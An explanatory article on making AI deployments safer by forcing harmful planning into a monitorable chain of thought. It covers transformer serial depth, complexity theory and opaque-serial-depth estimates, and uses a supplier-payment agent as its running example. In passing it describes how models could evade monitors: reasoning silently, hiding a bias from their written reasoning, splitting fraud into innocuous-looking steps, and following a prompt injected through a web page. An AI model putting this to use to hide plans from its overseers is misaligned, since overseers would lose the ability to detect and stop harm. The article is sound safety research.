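# Designing AI deployments so that harmful planning has to appear in readable text

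## Why a language model sometimes has to write in order to reason

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, produce text one small piece at a time. Many of them write a chain of thought before they answer, which is text that a model produces while working towards an answer and then reads back. AI companies run automated monitors over the chain of thought because a model that is about to do something harmful often writes that it will. But models also do silent reasoning, which is computation that affects the output without appearing as text, so nobody can see it by reading the chain of thought.

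Most language models share a design that limits how many dependent steps of computation they can do before they have to write something down and read it back. This limit suggests a way to make AI systems safer to deploy. Developers could arrange the tasks, tools and workflow so that a harmful plan would take more steps than the model can do silently. Part of the plan would then have to appear in text, where people or monitors could find it. How far developers can rely on this approach depends first on where the limit comes from.

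### Inside a forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually dozens, each of which recalculates the numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer has two components. The first, attention, lets each position in the text collect information from the positions before it, and the second then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token based on these probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The software adds this token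 to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

Information can travel through this machinery in only some directions. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the routes using h(i, ℓ) for the numbers at position i after layer ℓ, in a model with L layers. Attention carries information from h(i, ℓ) to h(j, ℓ+1), where j is the same position or a later one, so information never moves to a lower layer this way. It can return to the bottom only through the output, when h(i, L) determines the next token and that token enters the following pass as h(i+1, 0). This route carries little information, because one token out of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while each h(i, ℓ) is a list of thousands of numbers.

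A lower layer therefore can't use a result computed in a higher layer unless the model writes that result as a token. This limitation affects even ordinary questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain river rises. The model has to identify the country before it can find the capital, and sometimes it identifies the country in such a high layer that too few layers remain to find the capital. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on such two-part questions, in which Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66% of these failures by manually feeding the late result back into an earlier layer.

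A longer prompt makes a model's computation wider but never deeper, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*. The extra width helps with work that can be done in parallel, such as comparing two hundred invoices with two hundred orders, where no comparison depends on another. It does not help with serial steps, which need depth because each one cannot start until an earlier one has finished. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) centres on the contrast between the vast amount of parallel computation a transformer does and the limited amount of serial computation it can do without a chain of thought.

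### Ten lookups, four at a time

Imagine a table in which each row gives a code and the code to look up next. The task is to start from one code and do ten lookups in a row. Suppose a model can do four dependent lookups in one forward pass, and there is no shortcut.

After four lookups the pass has no layers left. The fourth result is near the top of the stack, and the fifth lookup needs it near the bottom, so the model writes the fourth code as a token. The second pass reads this token at the lowest layer, does four more lookups, and writes the eighth code. The third pass does the last two lookups and writes the answer. The task has taken three passes and left two intermediate codes in readable text. In general, a task of D serial steps, done C at a time, needs at least D/C passes, rounded up, and the number of intermediate tokens is at least one less than the number of passes. *Transformers,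 parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contains a proof that in the extreme case, a transformer with a single layer has to write at least k tokens to follow k links, unless the layer is very large for the length of the input.

However, the architecture forces the model to write only a little. Two codes are enough here, and the model doesn't have to explain what they are for. Real chains of thought contain full sentences because of training, not because the model has too few layers.

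The figure of four lookups per pass is also invented, and it is low for the best current models. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a test with chains of up to ten lookups, without writing anything before the answer. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on the same test. Astra would therefore not need to write out any steps for the ten-lookup task, so a safeguard designed around that task for GPT-5.5 would not work for Astra.

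All of this assumes an ordinary transformer. Tirosh and colleagues describe the narrow route through the token in order to propose a design that adds a wider one, which carries internal information down without text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

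### Having to write and tending to write

The best-known statement of the argument from architecture to safety is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. Korbak and colleagues argue that the harms that worry them most, such as a model sabotaging its developers' work or copying itself out of their control, probably require planning. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results, and in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to use the chain of thought as that memory. Because models first learn by predicting human writing, they also tend strongly to use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must put some of its reasoning into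 the chain of thought, and add, "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor might find something in a model's written reasoning. The first is necessity, meaning that the model cannot do the task without writing its reasoning. The second is propensity, a tendency to write reasoning even when the model could do without it. An experiment by He and colleagues gives a fairly stark example of necessity. When they erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on competition mathematics and made the models answer anyway, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Propensity probably explains much of what monitors catch on easier tasks. Korbak and colleagues quote an agent that had obeyed an instruction planted on a web page and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A model hardly needs to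 write that sentence to make the transfer. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each source.

The difference between a model's propensity to write out its reasoning and its need to do so matters little in practice when the model has no reason to hide its reasoning. It becomes decisive when the model has a plan that would benefit from concealment. Propensity is a habit from training, and different training, an instruction or an incentive to conceal can weaken it. Necessity does not depend on habit. If the plan takes more serial steps than the model can perform between one written token and the next, a model that avoids writing will form a worse plan or none at all.

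Models' habit of showing their reasoning in the chain of thought (CoT) looked fairly robust for a while. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same argument, Korbak said that models often failed to keep a piece of information out of their CoT even when told to. But OpenAI's more recent *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its CoT shows. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this mostly on tests that instructed the models to do so, and added that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". This is roughly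 what we would expect if models are becoming less inclined to show their reasoning but still need to write it out for harder tasks.

Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning to solve a hard task, the incriminating part may not appear in the text, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The model could write out harmless working and do the harmful part silently. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, have since observed something close to this in a harmless setting, a medical diagnosis task. Among correct answers that the model could not have reached without writing, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and the chain of thought almost never mentioned it. The text might also carry meanings that no outside reader can recover, and He and colleagues stress that their proofs do not require a chain of thought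 to be faithful or readable. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. Some will not, particularly once people routinely hand high-stakes decisions to AI systems.

### The claim a designer has to defend

Put together, the argument yields a claim about a particular deployment that is specific enough to be wrong. Let D be the serial demand of a harmful plan, the number of serial steps that the plan requires. Let C be the number of serial steps that the model can do silently. The designer needs

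D > C

and also needs the text that results to be readable, in the sense that a monitor could recognise the plan in it. If D is no greater than C, the model may be able to do all the planning out of sight. If D is greater but the text is unreadable, or covers only the innocent part of the work, the plan has passed through the text and the monitor has still missed it.

Both sides of the inequality must be worst-case values. D must count the steps of the shortest route to the harm, including routes that the designer did not think of. C must be the most that the model can do silently, which may be well above what it typically does. Both must also be in the same unit, which is awkward because an architecture's depth is measured in arithmetic operations and a plan's length in decisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a formal measure for the architecture, called opaque serial depth, which is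 the length of the longest computation a system can do between two points where its state is readable. Complexity theory identifies some tasks whose required depth demonstrably grows past any fixed limit, though harmful plans seldom resemble them.

C also changes from model to model. OpenAI found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests of models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitorability here means how well an observer can tell, from what is visible, what a system is doing and whether it is harmful. A deployment that satisfies the inequality with one model may fail it with the next, even if the workflow stays the same.

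Supplier payments are a good test of these ideas. A company might use an agent, a model that acts through software tools, to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and supplier records, decides which bills to pay on which day with the cash available, and sends instructions to the bank. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings for such agents. The harm in this case would be sending money to someone who has no right to it.

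Some versions of this harm need almost no planning. An agent that pays one false invoice has made one bad decision, which a model can easily do without writing out its reasoning, so the inequality fails and ordinary controls, such as a fixed list of approved bank accounts, have to deal with it. A scheme that runs for weeks is more likely to satisfy the inequality. Each payment has to look legitimate when it is made and leave enough cash for the next, so each choice depends on the balances left by earlier ones, and D may be large. Bürger and colleagues' result brings to mind an intermediate case, in which the agent needs pages of working to produce any decent schedule, but a slight preference for one supplier enters at a single point and is not written down. A monitor could read all the working and find only due dates, with no sign of the preference.

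Anyone relying on the inequality has to estimate what the harmful plan needs, bound and measure what the model can do without writing, and test whether the text it must write is readable. They also have to design the workflow and tools so that the model cannot work out the plan without writing that text, and judge whether the finished deployment supports the claim.

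## Working out whether a harmful plan needs more steps than one pass allows

A harmful plan's serial demand, D, can be lower than the number of steps in the plan, because the obvious way to do a task is often not the way with the fewest dependent steps, and a model may have learned a better one. Complexity theorists, who classify computational problems by the resources they need, have studied this issue for decades in connection with parallel computers. Extra processors greatly speed up some problems but barely help with others, and the theory that explains why also applies to transformers.

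### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which reads some ones and zeros and outputs a single one or zero. An AND gate outputs one only if all its inputs are one, and a majority gate outputs one only if more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it, and the gates on that path have to work one after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits have become the main way to measure what transformers can compute, because attention layers behave like parallel stages of computation.

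A single circuit accepts inputs of one length, so theorists work with families that have one circuit for each input length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve when the depth stays the same for every n and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. Because majority gates can count, TC0 includes adding up n numbers, multiplying, dividing and sorting.

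One forward pass of a fixed transformer is in TC0. Each layer takes weighted averages over the positions in the text and then does some arithmetic at each position. A constant-depth circuit can do both, as long as the number of bits the model uses to store each number grows only like log n, where n is the prompt length. A fixed number of layers therefore stacks a fixed number of these circuits, so the total depth stays constant however long the prompt is.

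A chain of thought takes a transformer outside TC0 because every token adds another pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the benefit depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the input length, n. If it grows only like log n, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

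Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a version that is easier to picture. A transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, however deep the circuit, because it can work out one gate per token and read the earlier results back. The proof shows only that some transformer with ideal weights could do this, whereas the limit on a single pass, which is the one that matters for safety, applies to every transformer.

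### Two tasks with the same number of steps

The task is to name the final order of five cards in a row after following a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation and treat applying them in sequence as multiplication, so the answer is the product g₁g₂…gₙ. The usual test case is the group A5, the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps of two cards can produce. In A5, reordering two instructions in the list usually changes the result.

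The obvious method multiplies g₁ by g₂, the result by g₃, and so on, which takes n − 1 multiplications in a row. A quicker method multiplies neighbouring pairs of instructions all at the same time, then combines the results in the same way until one is left. For 128 instructions, this takes seven rounds instead of 127 steps. The number of rounds still grows with n, so the pairing method does not fit inside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that no other method does either, but nobody has proved it.

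If we replace the cards with a clock hand that has 60 positions, and the instructions with moves such as "forward 17 minutes", order no longer matters. A circuit can add all the moves at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60, a computation in TC0. Both tasks have n steps, 60 possible answers and a natural procedure in which each step builds on the last, but only the card task seems to need circuit depth that grows with n. A plan can therefore look sequential but require no more serial computation than adding a list of numbers.

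### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues use these ideas to limit what a trained model can do without its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of depth at most d and size at most nˢ can reach on it:

ceiling(d, s) = max Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

Here C ranges over those circuits, x is a random input and y(x) is the right answer. The definition has to fix d and s in advance, because for any given input length a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input.

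Seriality has three degrees, defined by how shallow circuits (those in TC0) perform on a task. A task is inherently serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some inputs, average-case serial if every one fails on at least a fixed fraction of inputs, and maximally serial if none does better than guessing. Inherent seriality alone gives a designer little assurance, because a model could still succeed almost every time without writing out its reasoning. Suppose nearly all lists in the card task contain at most three instructions that move anything. In that case, He and colleagues prove, a shallow circuit can pick out those instructions and multiply them, however long the list is. By the same logic, a year-long scheme in which only three choices matter requires roughly as much serial computation as three choices would.

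If a shallow computation can only narrow the answer down to m candidates, the ceiling on the success rate is still at least 1/m. For example, when the task is to multiply a sequence of permutations drawn from all 120 permutations of five cards, a shallow circuit can count the odd permutations in the sequence and so learn whether the product is odd or even. That halves the candidates and doubles the success rate of a guess from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

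Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained. The necessity theorem applies when someone replaces the model's chain of thought with material that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The model then answers in a fixed number of passes, which together form one shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. By the depth theorem, no shallow computation can closely imitate a successful model's chain. The distance between the imitation and the real chain, measured as a difference in probabilities, is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. The locality theorem applies to the answer, which the model produces in one more pass after the chain. A shallow circuit must therefore be able to read the answer from the question and the finished chain, so any work needed to exceed the ceiling has to happen in the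 chain.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on the card task with lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that had learned to write every running product answered perfectly at all lengths. When the researchers replaced the chain of products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, against 0.0167 for guessing. Accuracy fell to the same level in models that went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

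Other models had to answer without a chain, although their training gave them the correct running product at every position. They could track about 8 instructions with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Tracking 110 instructions in eight layers requires far more than one multiplication per layer, so these models had presumably found something closer to the pairing method. A designer who had set D at 110 and C at 8 would have wrongly expected the model to need a chain.

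Another experiment shows that a model can fail at something its architecture allows. Four-layer models that wrote out only every second running product stayed at chance accuracy. Two multiplications per pass should be easy for an architecture that can track 30 instructions without writing out intermediate steps, so the failure probably reflects what the models learned in training.

Much larger open models also relied on a chain where the task did not require one. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the card task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With four rotations, it scored 0.62 with its full chain and 0.01 when filler replaced it. On the clock task, whose ceiling is 1, filler cut accuracy from 0.60 to 0.01, though they had expected it to do almost no harm. A collapse in accuracy when the chain is erased therefore shows that the model relies on its chain, but not by itself that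 the task requires one.

The losses of 0.52 to 0.82 in accuracy on competition mathematics should be read with the same caution, because nobody knows the ceilings of those benchmarks. Four models lost 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On the AIME, a harder American school competition, Qwen3-32B lost 0.82 on the 2024 paper and 0.69 on the 2025 paper. The four models' remaining accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.13 to 0.33, and the largest model's was the highest.

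Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, whereas shuffling its tokens did as much damage as erasing the whole chain. When Qwen3-32B could keep only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, it solved 33.3% of the problems, and that half already contained the answer to 38.3% of them. This fits the locality theorem well, since the final pass seems mostly to report a result already in the chain. The accuracy losses show how heavily these models depend on writing for hard mathematics, but they do not measure how much serial computation any problem requires.

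### Why no theorem certifies a deployment

The theorems hold for every transformer, but their bounds on the ceiling apply only to "sufficiently large" inputs, and how large depends on the model's depth and size. In the card experiments, the turning point rose from about 8 instructions to about 110 as the number of layers went from two to eight. The theorem does not give the turning point for a commercial model with dozens of layers. The bound for A5 also depends on the unproved conjecture that the card task lies outside TC0.

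A 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu needs no conjecture, but it applies only to absurdly long prompts. It concerns a transformer with L layers that has to apply L functions one after another, and it guarantees failure once the prompt is long enough relative to B, the product of the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the bits of precision. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, rearranged the condition to find the shortest prompt for which the guarantee holds:

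n* = B^(2^(4L))

For a model with 28 layers and 7 billion parameters, n* has more than 10³⁴ digits. The prompts in Kurtulush's experiments had a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

The bottleneck seems to show up at ordinary lengths, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Kurtulush tested three open models from 2024, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks and compared short direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought. The chain raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and MATH (competition problems). On MMLU and ARC, which mostly test knowledge, it added 0 to 4.6 points.

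The pattern within a single benchmark is more informative. Without a chain of thought, the largest model solved 45.5% of MATH problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With one, it solved between 82% and 89% however many equations the problem had. The gains on arithmetic persisted when Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers, so memorised answers cannot easily explain them.

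The comparison is confounded, as Kurtulush acknowledges. A chain gives the model more total computation as well as more serial steps, and MMLU and ARC may have been in the models' training data. A prediction that a chain would harm performance on shallow tasks was false. These models are also much weaker than current ones such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do ten dependent lookups without writing out the steps.

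Classifying harmful acts by inspection may be unreliable, judging by a failed check on benchmark labels. Kurtulush labelled each benchmark with a type of computation, such as following a chain of pointers, then asked another model to label 964 individual questions independently. Agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7. Plans for fraud or sabotage are unlikely to be easier to classify than these exam questions.

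### Four kinds of harmful act

A rough classification is still useful because it depends on where the thinking behind an act takes place, which is easier to judge than exact depth.

A recalled act relies on thinking done before the model saw the situation. For example, a model that deletes a company's files with a standard command learned the command in training and only has to decide to use it. A calculated act takes a few dependent steps, such as finding out which server holds the only copy of a file and then deleting that copy. A planned act requires many choices, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. An example might be a model copying itself out of its developers' control without anyone noticing.

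Finally, in a supplied act, the plan is already in the input. Someone may have sent the agent complete instructions, or an earlier session may have left a plan in a file. The plan may have taken weeks of thought, but D includes only the work left for the model, which may be no more than copying out the next instruction. The designer can still look for the plan in the incoming text, but can't argue that the model must write the plan itself.

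An act can change categories without any change in the model's architecture. A planned act becomes a recalled one once someone publishes a working recipe and a later model trains on it. A plan that is new to the designer may also have been in the model's training data. D > C has a realistic chance of holding only for planned acts and perhaps the longest calculated ones.

### Do the gravest harms need long planning?

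Complexity theory gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' view that the gravest harms probably require planning. Theorists often model planning as a Markov decision process, in which a planner repeatedly chooses an action, and the action and chance together determine a reward and the next state of the world. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that computing the best policy is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P, which few theorists expect to exist. The problem is even harder when the planner cannot fully observe the state, and an agent trying to avoid detection can rarely see what its auditors suspect.

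*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from the best policy to policies close to it. In the paper's environment, the planner sees two circuits, commits to one, and then picks gates from it. If all the picked gates output 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked. Choosing the right circuit requires knowing what the gates output, which in the worst case means evaluating them in order. Assuming a standard conjecture, no parallel method can come close to the best policy in every environment of this kind.

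The proof is sound, but Liu and colleagues built the environment so that a good decision would solve a problem already known to be serial. Few criminal schemes contain such a problem. Liu and colleagues also point out that a parallel method can solve most practical cases of a problem that is serial in general, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The second point applies to a thief, who needs a policy that works but not the best one.

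A further objection comes from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, which shows that planners can solve the problem very fast in parallel if chance plays no part. A planner can find the best two-step route between every pair of states at once, join these into the best four-step routes, and keep doubling, so that a 64-step plan takes six rounds. Six rounds may well fit within one forward pass of a large model. But the method is limited by the size of the table it needs, which has an entry for every pair of states. Twenty invoices, each either paid or unpaid, have more than a million possible combinations, and so more than a trillion pairs.

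An agent can also offload some of the serial computation to its environment. Liu and colleagues note that a system predicting how objects move needs only a small step to update a complete record of their positions. It needs a long computation when it loses track of something and has to replay everything since the last reliable observation. An agent with software tools rarely has to replay anything, because it can act, read the result and decide what to do next. It may then be able to take a hundred actions by making a hundred small decisions, without a long plan. Monitors would see all the actions, but each might look reasonable, and the agent would not have to write down what they were for.

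Parallel guessing is a weaker substitute for serial planning. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a task in which a model must say which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length can solve it, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance, assuming another standard conjecture. In a simplified version, where each written step reveals the neighbours of one point and the network consists of two separate paths of length L, L − 1 steps guarantee the right answer, while fewer than about half that many give exactly 50% accuracy. On networks with many junctions, the number of parallel attempts needed grew exponentially with the number of junctions.

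A majority vote is a demanding standard for a harm, however, because the attacker may need only one success. If a scheme depends on ten yes-or-no choices and only one combination works, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. Agents that handle thousands of accounts could make that many attempts, though the failures might well raise an alarm first. With twenty such choices, the chance falls to about one in a million, and guessing is no longer much of a threat.

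The claim about the gravest harms therefore holds only in a narrower form. A harm has high serial demand if it requires many dependent choices, most of which matter, and the model cannot rely on a familiar recipe or outside record instead of working through them. High serial demand is more likely when it is uncertain what will happen next. Some attempts at sabotage or escape may meet these conditions, but the theory does not show that most do.

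### Four acts by the payment agent

The agent that pays a company's suppliers could commit a harm of each kind.

| Act | Kind | What the agent has to work out | Could D exceed C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice for goods that never arrived | Recalled | Only whether to pay | No |
| Paying a settled bill again in a week with cash to spare | Calculated | Whether the balance covers this payment and everything else due | Very unlikely |
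| Diverting money over twelve weeks while paying every genuine supplier on time | Planned | How each payment affects the choices in later weeks | Possibly |
| Following forged payment instructions in a supplier's file | Supplied | Only whether to follow them | No |

An agent planning to pay a settled bill a second time might have to consider hundreds of bills to find out whether there is enough cash, but it can add them up in parallel. More bills mean more additions, but hardly any more steps that have to happen in sequence. Giving the agent a longer list would therefore do very little to force its reasoning into text.

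Of the four schemes, only the twelve-week one plausibly satisfies the inequality, and even that estimate depends on details. A planner who works through the weeks in order takes twelve dependent steps. If the agent knows every bill and receipt in advance, the doubling method reduces this to four rounds, provided the agent can simplify the accounts enough to keep the table small. For example, it might track only the bank balance and the total owed instead of every combination of invoices. If the agent instead takes what seems safe each Friday and waits for the new balance, it may need only a short calculation each week.

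These estimates are for the same theft, and D has to cover the shortest route to it, so the designer cannot use twelve steps without ruling out the shorter routes. Customers who pay at unpredictable times would make the doubling method harder to use. Having little spare cash would make week-by-week improvisation riskier, because an early mistake could leave a supplier unpaid in week nine. Both conditions would raise D, but neither sets a firm lower limit on it.

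A designer can at least look for evidence that an estimate is too high. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities with the chain of thought withheld. If a model could still arrange the twelve-week scheme, that would show that D is no greater than C.

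## Checking how much hidden depth the model's architecture allows

The other side of the inequality, C, is the number of serial steps that a model can do without writing them out. The architecture limits C, and anyone who knows the architecture can calculate a version of that limit before training starts. Opaque serial depth counts operations that have to happen in order, rather than layers, because a layer is not a fixed amount of work. A single attention layer contains many of these operations, and some models run the same layers several times for each token.

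### Counting operations on the longest path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a neural network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or applies a function to a single number. They define the depth of a network that computes the function f as

depth(f) = min_c max_p length(p)

Here c ranges over circuits that compute f, p ranges over the paths through c from input to output, and length(p) is the number of gates on p. Because the definition takes the minimum over circuits, a wastefully designed network does not count as deeper than an efficient one with the same outputs. The definition also limits circuit size to a fixed power of the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which rules out giant tables of stored answers.

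Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the forward passes a model makes while writing an answer as one large circuit, and mark the points in it that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the longest series of computation steps between marked points. In an ordinary transformer every token is a marked point, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

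Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real model. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the model's own code describes one. The algorithm starts at a readable point and works backwards through the operations that produced it. The depth at each operation is the operation's own depth plus the largest depth among its inputs. Simple operations have depth 1. Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can use the pairing method from the card task. Each branch stops when it reaches another readable point, and the largest total from any starting point is the bound.

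Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, and the hidden units then replace any negative total with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input to multiply, so it needs one multiplication and one replacement step, a depth of 2.
- The second does its multiplications in parallel (1), adds four products in two rounds (2) and replaces negatives (1), a depth of 4.
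- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), a depth of 3.

The total depth is 9. Adding width increases depth much less than adding layers does. Widening both hidden layers from 4 units to 4,096 would raise the total only to 29, because each of the two sums would take twelve rounds instead of two.

### From nine operations to eleven thousand

The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts:

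| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. The steps before the first layer and after the last add 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 to this total. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

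Working out these figures by hand takes hours and is error-prone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds from a model's code, although its bounds are about 28% higher than the hand-derived ones because it misses some ways of combining steps. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token, and the program gave a depth of 4,096. For Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters, it gave 11,268.

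Mixture-of-experts models would plausibly be shallower for their size, since experts sit side by side instead of on top of one another. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, largely because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48. Per layer, the figures are about 146 for the mixture-of-experts model and 235 for Gemma, and some of the remaining gap may come from normalisation steps in Gemma's layers that have nothing to do with experts. The calculation also assumed a text of 512 tokens against Gemma's 128,000, but this matters little, because the hand calculation for Gemma 3 12B falls by only 128 at 512 tokens.

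### Which points can people read?

All these figures depend on treating tokens as readable and everything else as opaque, a choice that can affect the result far more than the arithmetic does. If people could not read the chain of thought, 1,000 forward passes would form one opaque computation about 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to check whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The other is to consider what training optimized that information for. If training mainly pushed it to imitate human writing or look good to human judges, it should mean roughly what people take it to mean. Rewards for solving problems weaken this argument, because they push the text to be useful to the model whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen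 and colleagues still expect current reasoning models' chains of thought to be readable, but say that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

Even a readable point shows only a snapshot of the model's work. In one example, a model's draft reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. A reader can tell from the drafts that the model's best guess has changed, but not why.

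Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind Sheffield and colleagues' document on opaque serial depth, wanted a rule that people could apply before a model exists. The rule counts a point as readable if the output there is rooted in natural language, which requires three conditions. First, the model learned in pre-training to produce human material at that point, such as text, code or images. Second, it can output only tokens that got their meaning from pre-training, so developers cannot add invented symbols or raw lists of numbers. Third, developers have not altered the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as a copy of its internal state.

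The rule also forbids training that sends corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were ordinary internal numbers. Such training would adjust the tokens slightly to suit the next pass, and a person might not be able to understand the changes.

The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixture as readable because training has not changed and only a few possibilities seem to matter in practice. Redwood Research counts it as opaque because pre-training did not include such mixtures. For a chain of 1,000 mixtures, the depths calculated under these two classifications differ by a factor of about 1,000.

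Redwood Research's rule is deliberately lenient about ordinary chains of thought. If reinforcement learning turns a chain into gibberish, its tokens still count as rooted in natural language, because nobody could have known before training that this would happen. A low depth therefore means that a long computation has to pass through tokens, but it doesn't ensure that a monitor will understand them.

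### A formula for ordinary transformers

Redwood Research also allows more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. For an ordinary transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values the model holds for each token, the length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length would add 60, doubling the width would add 240, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160. If the model did 1,000 steps of reasoning in its internal numbers before writing anything, the depth would be 5,160,000.

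An absolute depth figure means little without the method used to calculate it. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 5,728 with their program and 4,490 by hand, while Redwood Research gets 1,954. Redwood Research's figure is lower because its gates can do several small operations at once and take two 16-bit numbers as a single value, and because its calculation does some steps in parallel that the others count in sequence.

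The measure can also overstate a model's capacity for hidden planning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing learned in training, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Redwood Research accepts that this is a flaw in its definition. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest figure could therefore reject a harmless design.

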